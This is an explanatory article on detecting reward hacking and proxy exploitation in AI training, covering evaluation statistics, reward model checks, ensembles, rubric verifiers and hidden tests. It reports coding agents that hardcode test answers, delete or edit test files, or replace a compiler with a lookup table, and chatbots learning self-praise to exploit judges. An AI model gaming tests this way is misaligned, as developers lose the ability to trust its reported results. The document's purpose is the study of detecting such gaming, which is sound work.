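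These formulas assume that comparisons are independent. Ten judgements of answers to the same prompt give a team less information than judgements on ten different prompts. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same question can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. Tripling the standard error multiplies the required number of comparisons by nine, which would turn 1,530 into almost 14,000. Using several AI judges creates the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared a test that treats every judge's vote as independent with one that allows for correlated votes on the same item. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, only the first test found a significant difference.

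Detecting rare failures takes far more data than detecting changes in an average. If a team sees no failures in 300 independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. A chatbot that fails in one of every thousand conversations would have a 74% chance of passing such a test, and would then fail about 10,000 times in 10 million conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a 10% chance of including such a failure.

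Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this by extrapolating. They estimate the probability that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than only recording whether it did. The highest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so a small test can forecast what a larger one would find. Their forecasts worked across up to three orders of magnitude, for example from a thousand queries to a million. The method depends on later queries being similar to the ones tested.

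### Why one final check can be affordable

A final check has to estimate only one or two averages, so the noise in individual judgements largely cancels out. With 1,530 comparisons, the standard error of a 60% win rate is about 1.25 percentage points. Optimisation requires working out which answers are better, with much less averaging to reduce the noise. Huang and colleagues scored 51,200 answers in their training run. One human judgement of each would cost about 17 times as much as the 3,060 comparisons in the final check, and every answer's score would still be very noisy. A developer would also have to pay again for each run with different settings.

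Delay matters too. A 100-step training run that waited two weeks for retention results after every step would take almost four years.

Saving a check for the end also preserves its value as evidence. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which training produces an *aligned* AI, one that does what its developers intend, only 10% of the time. The developers' test passes 90% of aligned AIs and fails 90% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 attempts, 9 of the 10 aligned AIs pass and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. According to the post, if the developers instead trained the AI to pass the test, and the test were easy to circumvent, a pass would probably leave that chance near 10%.

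The post acknowledges that a poor test helps much less. If only 1% of attempts are aligned and aligned AIs are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance that an AI is aligned to only 2%. A commenter adds that the attempts may succeed or fail together, in which case trying another method gains little. The post also suggests combining several independent tests. In the first example, passing a second test of the same quality would raise the chance from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would leave it at 50% if both tests made exactly the same errors.

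### Estimating how much error is shared

A team can't find out how much error two measures share by comparing them with each other. In the last row of the first table, the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the proxy and the check each have a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.9. These figures would be the same if quality had a variance of 1.9 and each measure had a small independent error with a variance of 0.1. In both cases the check averages 3.8 when the proxy is 4, but true quality averages 2 in the first case and 3.8 in the second. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove more generally that the scores of any number of AI judges can't, on their own, separate an error they all share from true quality.

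The team therefore needs some cases where it knows the target from another source, such as careful expert judgements. It can subtract the expert's score from both the proxy and the check, then correlate the two differences. With 100 such cases and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, which is precise enough for the team to recognize a serious problem.

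Noise in the expert's scores biases this estimate, because subtracting the same mistake from both measures makes their errors look related. If the two errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and the expert's noise also has a variance of 1, the estimated correlation will be 0.5 instead of 0. Afrin and Shihab propose using two experts or other reference measures, with one subtracted from the proxy and the other from the check. The covariance of the results is the true cov(X, Y), provided the references' errors are independent of each other and of the errors being studied. Two experts who both overrate confident prose would violate that condition.

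Good references are scarce. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible references. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they disagreed more where there was no answer key. Afrin and Shihab also tried to compute a guaranteed upper limit on the judges' error variance from 80 pairs of answers, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, far larger than the typical estimated variance of 0.017. They calculate that a useful guarantee would take around 100,000 pairs. A rough estimate without a guarantee needs far fewer.

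When questions have known answers, researchers can compare models' mistakes directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. On a four-option question, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. The study found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

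Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels, which is one sign of correlated errors. If two judges each match the correct label 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they should agree with each other only 68% of the time. Noisy labels can produce the same pattern, though, because two perfect judges would agree with each other even when the label was wrong. The paper notes that disagreement among its human raters may explain part of the result.

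In A/B tests, some of the shared error is the sampling luck that Tripuraneni and colleagues had to correct for. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, put its size in a formula:

observed covariance = true covariance + 4Ω/n,

where Ω is the covariance between the two metrics across individual users and n is the number of users in each experiment. Suppose each metric has a variance of 1 across users, the two have a correlation of 0.6, and each experiment has 10,000 users. The noise term is then 0.00024. If true effects typically have a size of 0.01, their covariance can't exceed 0.0001, so most of the observed relation would be noise. Averaging over more experiments of the same size doesn't remove it.

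*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that shared noise exaggerates how well a proxy performed. Bibaut and colleagues remove this noise with a *jackknife*, which multiplies each user's result by an effect estimated from all the other users, so that no user's noise affects both factors. For a single launch decision, a team can get much the same protection by choosing the winner with one group of users and checking it with another.

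An estimate made before optimisation may also go out of date. In a small experiment with one model in one coding environment, *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* found that training against one detector of cheating sometimes made other detectors, which were not used in training, less effective.

### Conditions for detection

A separate measure can be expected to reveal proxy exploitation when four conditions hold:

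- **Separate errors.** The check's error doesn't rise as optimisation raises the proxy. In the notation above, cov(Y, P) = 0, which makes the check's average equal to the target's at every proxy score.
- **Enough data.** The sample is large enough to detect the smallest decline, or the rarest failure, that would change the decision to launch.
- **Cases like those in use.** The test prompts resemble what users will actually ask.
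- **Coverage of the exploited region.** The sample includes enough of the answers through which the proxy went up.

Real traffic is the obvious source of realistic cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* replays the beginnings of past conversations and has the new model continue them. WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, was informative but predicted misbehaviour in use much less well than these replayed conversations did. Past traffic becomes less representative when users find new applications, developers connect new tools, or a more capable model attracts different requests.

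Even a representative sample can contain too few exploited answers to reveal the problem. Suppose exploitation affects one answer in a thousand, and all the exploited answers are in the top 1% by proxy score. A random sample needs about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including an exploited one. Within the top 1%, one answer in ten is exploited, so a random sample of about 30 gives the same chance. The team would still need the larger sample to estimate average quality, and sampling only the top 1% would miss exploitation that slightly raised the scores of many answers lower down.

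## Held-out preferences and second reward models as checks

Before optimisation, developers can test whether a reward model predicts human preferences that they left out of its training data. This test takes few resources, but it uses answers written before the policy changed. During optimisation, developers can score the policy's current answers with a second reward model or some other judge. This works only if the second judge doesn't make the same mistakes as the original reward model.

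### Accuracy on held-out preferences

A reward model's *accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Noisy labels limit how high it can be. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* flips a quarter of its training labels to imitate human disagreement. If test labels were that noisy, a perfect reward model would score only 75%, and one that recognised the better answer 90% of the time would score 70%.

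In the simple case of regressional Goodhart, where quality and error are independent and normally distributed, accuracy determines what share of the proxy's gain also appears in the target. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work out this relation numerically, but it simplifies to

real share = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2)),

where accuracy means agreement with true quality. At 60% accuracy, about 10% of the gain is real. At 75% the share is half, and at 90% it is about 90%.

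Wen and colleagues tested this prediction on ten reward models, all built from the same Llama 3 model but trained with different shares of the labels flipped. They optimised a copy of a chatbot against each one, then treated each reward model in turn as the target and the other nine as proxies. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of preference pairs, and calculated what share of the possible gain in the target each proxy had achieved. The rank correlation between accuracy and share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning method.

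Accuracy was therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different policies. With one model as the target, the target score barely fell even under heavy best-of-n selection. With another, selecting with nearly every proxy eventually lowered the target score. Independent normal errors can't cause such a decline, so some of these proxies had errors that were more harmful than independent normal ones, and their accuracy didn't reveal this.

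Wen and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues whose subtitle states the general problem: "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible one. High accuracy can hide rare flaws, as can a high correlation between proxy and target. If one answer in 10,000 gets a wildly inflated score, a test of 1,000 random pairs of answers has an 82% chance of containing no such answer.

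### When the test answers aren't the policy's answers

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, and that source may not be the policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different sets of answer pairs. Some pairs came from the policy and others from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by other models. A stronger reward model, ArmoRM, labelled all the pairs and served as the target. The table shows three of the five models.

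| Share of training prompts using the policy's answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

The reward model in the last row had the highest accuracy of the five on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and the lowest on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues report that reward models with this pattern worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. A developer who tested only on the held-out pairs would have chosen the worst of the five.

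Wen and colleagues found less benefit in testing on the policy's answers. Doing so changed the rank correlation between accuracy and results from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-n, and from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO. The two studies' findings probably differ because they made their reward models differently. Flipping labels should make a reward model worse on all kinds of answers, so almost any test set will expose the damage, while changing which answers it learns from makes it better on some and worse on others.

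The quality of the test answers mattered more in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. They suggest that PPO optimises harder and so moves the policy towards better answers, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

### Why the gaps between scores matter

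A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. Best-of-n uses only that order to pick the top answer, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. Reinforcement learning also uses the distances between scores. If a reward model gives almost the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, training gets little signal for changing the policy.

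Razin and colleagues measure these distances by *reward variance*, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's answers to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn answers. They prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold, other things being equal. The bound applies to the target as well as the proxy, because a policy that hardly changes can't improve on either.

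A second theorem shows that accuracy can matter little for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable probability for each answer. For any starting policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the target arbitrarily slowly because it gives nearly equal scores to all the likely answers. There is also an almost completely inaccurate one that raises the target quickly, because it gives a very high score to a single excellent answer while misranking nearly everything else. A third theorem shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the starting policy, since a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

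To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed the target's scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model was 100% accurate, but once they put all the scores on the same scale, its reward variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the five imperfect models. When they trained a small chatbot, Pythia-2.8B, the perfectly accurate model raised the target much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy worked better than training on the target itself.

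After one training pass, the gain in the target correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative figures come from a handful of reward models, including the deliberately handicapped one, and Razin and colleagues warn that the relation can differ elsewhere. The correlations also cover only early training. In longer runs, gains from the imperfect proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse, and accuracy usually protects against that.

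High variance alone doesn't show that a reward model is good. In a further experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most. But it was inaccurate, and the target didn't rise to match.

### Which benchmarks predict the results of optimisation

Since 2025, several groups have designed benchmarks for reward models and tested whether high scores lead to better policies. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, in which a reward model mostly has to pick the one good answer out of four. They scored 113 reward models this way, then had each one choose the best of 16 answers from a single chatbot on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on these tests. Choosing the best of 16 moves the policy only 1.8 nats from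 its starting point, so this correlation is weak evidence about heavier optimisation.

The benchmark was much less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because they had been built on a different starting model from the policy's. Policies also did worse when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own setup instead of using the finished model.

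*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in how well the policies did, while accuracy on the CARE benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual tastes, reports a significantly higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks, for both best-of-n and PPO.

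When reward models write out their reasons, checking those reasons seems to help a great deal in predicting the quality of the resulting policies. *R-Align* compared two scores on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. Plain accuracy was between 73% and 76% for all the models and correlated at only 0.37 with policy quality. A score that gave credit only when the choice was correct and the reasoning sound correlated at 0.95. This fits the earlier finding that many correct choices rest on spurious cues, which optimisation can turn into faults.

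Wen and colleagues tried simpler changes. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the measure and optimisation method. With a fixed budget for human comparisons, extra answers helped for best-of-n but made no significant difference for PPO. Matching the test prompts to the subject being evaluated also mattered for best-of-n. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with results on mathematics, while the correlation for chat, coding or safety prompts never exceeded 0.34. Under PPO, the correlation for mathematics prompts was only 0.15.

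The large correlations for *RewardBench 2*, *R-Align* and *Personalized RewardBench* all come from the people who proposed the winning measure, so they need independent confirmation. They also depend on how each group judged the finished policies. If a language model labels the benchmark and a similar one grades the policies, their shared preferences will raise the correlation. Malik and colleagues note a related risk when a benchmark reuses prompts from the tests later used to grade the policy. They took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased real user conversations.

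### Splitting the preference data in two

Even a good benchmark only predicts what will happen, so developers also want to monitor the policy as it trains. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their human comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then optimised policies against the models from the first half and scored the same policies with the models from the second.

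The two scores agreed closely early in training but later diverged in every run, with the second model giving the lower score. The gap grew as the scores rose, and larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Bai and colleagues call these experiments inconclusive because both models could fail in the same way.

The split exposes some exploitation, because a reward model makes accidental errors that depend on which comparisons it was trained on, and a model trained on other comparisons won't repeat them. But both halves came from the same pool of judges, so both models will have any bias those judges share. Suppose the accidental part of each model's error has a variance of 3 and the shared part a variance of 1. By the formula in the previous section, the second model then reveals 75% of the true shortfall. If ten times as much data cut the accidental variance to 0.3, the shortfall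 would be smaller, but the second model would reveal only 23% of it. Closer agreement between the two models can therefore mean that only the shared bias is left.

A gap between the two scores also doesn't show by itself that the policy has got worse, since regression to the mean produces one too. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, training improved the policies on both scores, so they detected a growing overestimate of the improvement.

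### What a shared pretraining run hides

Reward models can also share errors from an earlier stage of training. Developers usually start with a language model trained on a large body of general text (*pretraining*), then adjust it on human comparisons (*fine-tuning*). In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) measured how much the first stage matters. They pretrained a model from scratch five times on the same body of text, changing only the random seed, which affects the starting values and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each of the five models five times, again changing only the seed, which gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size.

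The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out preferences. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they differed greatly when Eisenstein and colleagues used them for best-of-n selection. When choosing from 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time. The answers a reward model chose also got higher scores from reward models that shared its pretraining run than from those that didn't. Larger models showed the same gap, and reinforcement learning made all the models disagree more.

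A second reward model from the same pretraining run will miss some exploitation that an otherwise identical model from a different run would catch. Bai and colleagues' reward models were pretrained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the split may have understated reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues' own five pretraining runs used the same text source and model design, so models from different companies could differ more.

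Eisenstein and colleagues also tested whether a judge misses exploitation when it shares the proxies' preference data. They scored the policies with two larger judges: a reward model fine-tuned on that data, and PaLM-2, a general language model that had never seen it and was instructed to choose the better answer. Both judges mostly agreed about which training methods worked best, but PaLM-2 found more cases in which stronger optimisation lowered the policy's win rate. These cases are clear examples of detection because the proxy score improved at the same time.

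### Ensembles reduce exploitation without detecting all of it

Instead of keeping the second reward model as a check, developers can put several reward models into the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested this with *ensembles* of five small reward models that shared their pretraining and data and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. One method used the lowest of the five scores. Another used

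average score − λ × variance of the scores,

so that the policy lost reward wherever the models disagreed.

With λ = 0.5, an answer that four models score at 3 and the fifth at −2 has an average of 2 and a variance of 4, so its final score is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. An answer that all five score at 2 keeps its score of 2. The penalty works well against a mistake that only one model makes. If all five wrongly score an answer at 3, the variance is 0 and the answer keeps its full score.

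The experiment used a larger reward model as the target. With best-of-n, both methods avoided overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. The final target score was about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Averaging the five scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels. Under PPO, the two methods reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced performance.

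These results show mitigation of proxy exploitation, as measured by the target. The experiment did not test whether a developer without such a target could use disagreement among the five models to detect exploitation. As in the OpenAI experiment, any bias in the target would have counted as quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They used reward models to choose the best of 64 summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the choices with the unoptimised policy's summaries. The chosen summaries won on 90.0% of prompts with an ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs, 87.3% with five models from the same run, and 85.3% with a typical single model. In reinforcement learning, training against a single model often made the larger model's scores fall, while training against an ensemble from different runs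 rarely did.

But some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble. In the human preference data for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes easy to avoid. Eisenstein and colleagues found these faults by reading the text and counting features, because the faults were not visible in the ensemble's scores. They suggest that all five models extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy moved far from the training data.

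### Judges from other model families

More recent experiments use judges built by different companies. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, on medical and scientific questions. Each question had a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. One language model (the *verifier*) decided which criteria each answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, but these scores were not used in training.

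With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share of the verifier's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions, and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. These figures cover only the newly credited criteria at each stage, so they can't be read directly as the share of the total gain that was false. They may also be too low, since a criterion counted as wrongly credited only if all three panel members rejected it.

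HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, better shows how much improvement remained. Under the weak verifier, the chatbot's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it was still rising at the end. The weak verifier's own score kept rising even as the HealthBench score fell, so a developer watching only the verifier's score would have had no reason to stop.

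Running three frontier models throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a check that needs no judge. The policy writes answers while given the rubric, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unaided. Within each of the four main runs, this measure had a correlation of at least 0.91 with the panel's score, and it peaked within 100 steps of that score. It can't be expected to expose a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has absorbed the rubric.

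The rubrics were a serious problem. The three-model panel preferred the medical chatbot trained under the strong verifier to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and very little penalised errors or padding. Using judges from three companies had exposed the verifier's mistakes, but as long as the judges used the same rubric, they missed what it left out.

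The judgements made without rubrics could also be wrong. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but no humans compared the finished chatbots. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only one policy in each condition and that the panel and the verifiers may share errors.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this uncertainty by planting the error themselves. They add a bonus of 0.5 to a language model judge's score whenever an answer has some irrelevant feature, such as praising itself or using certain words. The score without the bonus is the clean measure. A small Qwen3 chatbot learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation began earlier when the feature tended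 to accompany good answers at the start of training.

The researchers then tested the finished chatbots on other benchmarks. On HealthBench, the original chatbot scored 42.8, and training without a bonus raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for certain words raised the score about a third as much, to 44.4. A bonus for phrases of blessing raised it less than a tenth as much, to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1, which is 6.7 points below the original.

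Another benchmark, Arena-Hard, missed some of the damage. Among the chatbots trained to follow instructions, the self-praising one scored 23.7 on a test of that skill, compared with 33.3 for the one trained without a bonus. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers in pairs, the self-praising chatbot scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge is also biased toward the features these chatbots had learned to produce. A two-point difference could have other causes, but the result is consistent with a shared error.

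Even an accurate measure of overall success can miss a fault. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies in simulation against a learned visual reward, while the simulator independently recorded the true outcome of every attempt. Task success rose during training, but one kind of failure also became more common. To notice this, a developer would have needed to count that failure separately.

### People as the check

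Bai and colleagues describe a more rigorous test than a second reward model, in which people compare copies of the policy saved throughout training. A team needs about 780 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that people prefer one copy to the next 55% of the time, so comparing ten successive copies takes about 7,000. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) says that human evaluation is also too slow to provide scores during training, and that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation therefore used artificial targets. The paper compares saved copies in pairs and converts their win rates into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players.

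Human judges are good at catching errors that a reward model picked up by accident. They would presumably have marked down the chatbot that apologised in every answer, because they had never wanted constant apologies. They are much less likely to catch a fault that the reward model learned from people's real preferences, such as a bias towards length. According to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), users tend to prefer long answers and reward models can learn the same bias. If new judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a policy that has learned only to pad its answers will win 60% of comparisons in a human evaluation.

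Many evaluations now correct for length, but a team can correct only for biases it already knows about. It can also change what it asks judges to do. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its verdict when it stopped using the rubrics, though the judges and chatbots were the same. Human judges might also reach a different verdict if a team asked them to check each factual claim before choosing an answer and gave them the time and sources to do it.

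## Hidden tests for coding agents

Coding agents are language models that write a program, run it and revise it until it seems to work. The developer usually supplies some tests, each of which runs the program on an input and checks the result. The agent can rerun these visible tests after every change, so the share that pass becomes a proxy for the target, which is a program that does what the developer asked. When the agent has finished, the developer can run *hidden tests*, which the agent has never seen. Repeating a test on the same program normally gives the same result, so hidden tests avoid most of the noise in human ratings. Their value depends on which behaviours they cover and whether every correct program passes them.

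### Hiding a random share of the tests

The simplest way to make hidden tests is to set aside some of the existing ones. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) did this with 154 hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench collection, withholding a random 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. Each agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, the visible tests and the script that ran them. The agent could edit any of these files, so cheating was easy.

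On nine of the problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong. For the other 145, the table gives the number of programs with each outcome after people reviewed the suspicious cases.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program that works | 112 | 61 | 85 |
| Honest program that fails | 31 | 51 | 54 |
| Heuristic program | 1 | 30 | 0 |
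| Hardcoded answers to tests | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Changed the test files | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Deleted the test files | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A heuristic program uses some method but doesn't solve the general problem. One of Claude Code's programs worked out the answer for small inputs and returned 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these programs as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, since they could be an honest best effort. Gemini's deletions of tests were mostly harmless, because its program had already passed them.

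On these 145 problems, nine programs across the three agents passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Two had hardcoded answers and three were heuristic. The other four were false alarms, legitimate programs that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. The hidden tests caught both hardcoded programs that had passed the visible tests, but only three of the six heuristic ones. The three they missed were all written by Claude Code.

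Hardcoding was much more common on the nine problems with faulty tests. Codex hardcoded answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. One of these problems asks for any pair of numbers with a certain property, but for one input the tests accept only the pair (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the answer. Three of the nine hardcoded programs also passed the hidden tests, perhaps because they copied only the unusual answers and solved the rest of the problem properly.

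### Why a random split inherits blind spots

A random split works well against memorised answers because they fail on almost any new input. A heuristic program is different, since its flaw doesn't depend on which tests the agent saw. Suppose that k of the original tests would expose a flaw. The program passes the visible tests only if all k of those tests happen to be among the hidden ones. If each test has a 30% chance of being hidden, the probability that the program passes the visible tests and then fails a hidden one is

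0.3^k, for k of at least 1.

The chance that every test exposing a flaw is hidden is 30% if one test would expose it, 9% if two would and under 3% if three would. Otherwise, at least one visible test exposes the flaw, so the agent can fix it or fail that test. If none of the original tests would expose the flaw, the program passes every visible and hidden test. Splitting the tests can therefore add little except against memorisation and flaws that very few tests cover, which fits the finding that each of the four false alarms failed a single hidden test. Gabor and colleagues attribute the three missed heuristic programs to a poor choice of test cases in the original problem.

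*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger example, a C compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. The compiler was developed against a standard collection of over 900 C programs and compiled all of them correctly. When Zhao and colleagues ran it on 299 tests, about half of them drawn from that same collection, it failed about 50. Nearly all the failures were among the 61 tests that used invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. A C compiler should reject such programs, but this one compiled them.

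The standard collection checks that valid programs produce the right output but never checks that invalid ones produce an error. Hiding a random 30% of it, or any other share, would not have revealed this fault. A random split only gives held-out data for the same measure, and finding the fault took a different kind of test.

### Tests that combine features

SpecBench has 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines of code to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The hidden tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test checks all three in a single query. Each task has on average 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones, and a reference program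 passes them all.

Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by the gap

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden,

where each s is the share of tests that the program passes. In their main example of a gap, a database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, so Δ was 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share information. After joining employees to departments, for instance, the grouping code couldn't find the columns that came from the second table.

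Almost all the agents had close to perfect visible scores, so those scores were nearly useless for comparing them. Hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under each of three search strategies, the procedures for choosing which version of a program to work on next.

Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the number of possible feature interactions grows much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

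Giving the agents more time to search didn't reliably narrow the gap between visible and hidden test scores. The typical gap never closed and in several settings it grew, and the worst gaps often grew too. One run on the C compiler task shows how this can happen. An early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version looked up each visible test program in a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search strategy kept whichever version had the higher visible score, which was the table.

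An earlier version of the study, on programs that speed up AI training, also found that longer searches widened the gap between visible and hidden results. The visible score was the speed of one operation tested alone, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training run. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the hidden score by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The study counted every visible gain without a hidden gain as reward hacking, which seems too broad. If an operation takes 1% of training time, doubling its speed makes training only about 0.5% faster, and random variation in timing could easily hide that gain.

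### Does a gap show exploitation?

Less capable models had larger gaps in SpecBench, although their visible scores were about as high as those of stronger models. Exploitation could produce this pattern, but so could inability, because combining features is harder than implementing them one at a time. For example, an agent might make honest mistakes that leave each feature working 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its program would pass about 95% of single-feature tests, 77% of tests that combine five features and 60% of tests that combine ten. The gap would be 18 points with five features and 35 with ten, even if the agent had never seen a test.

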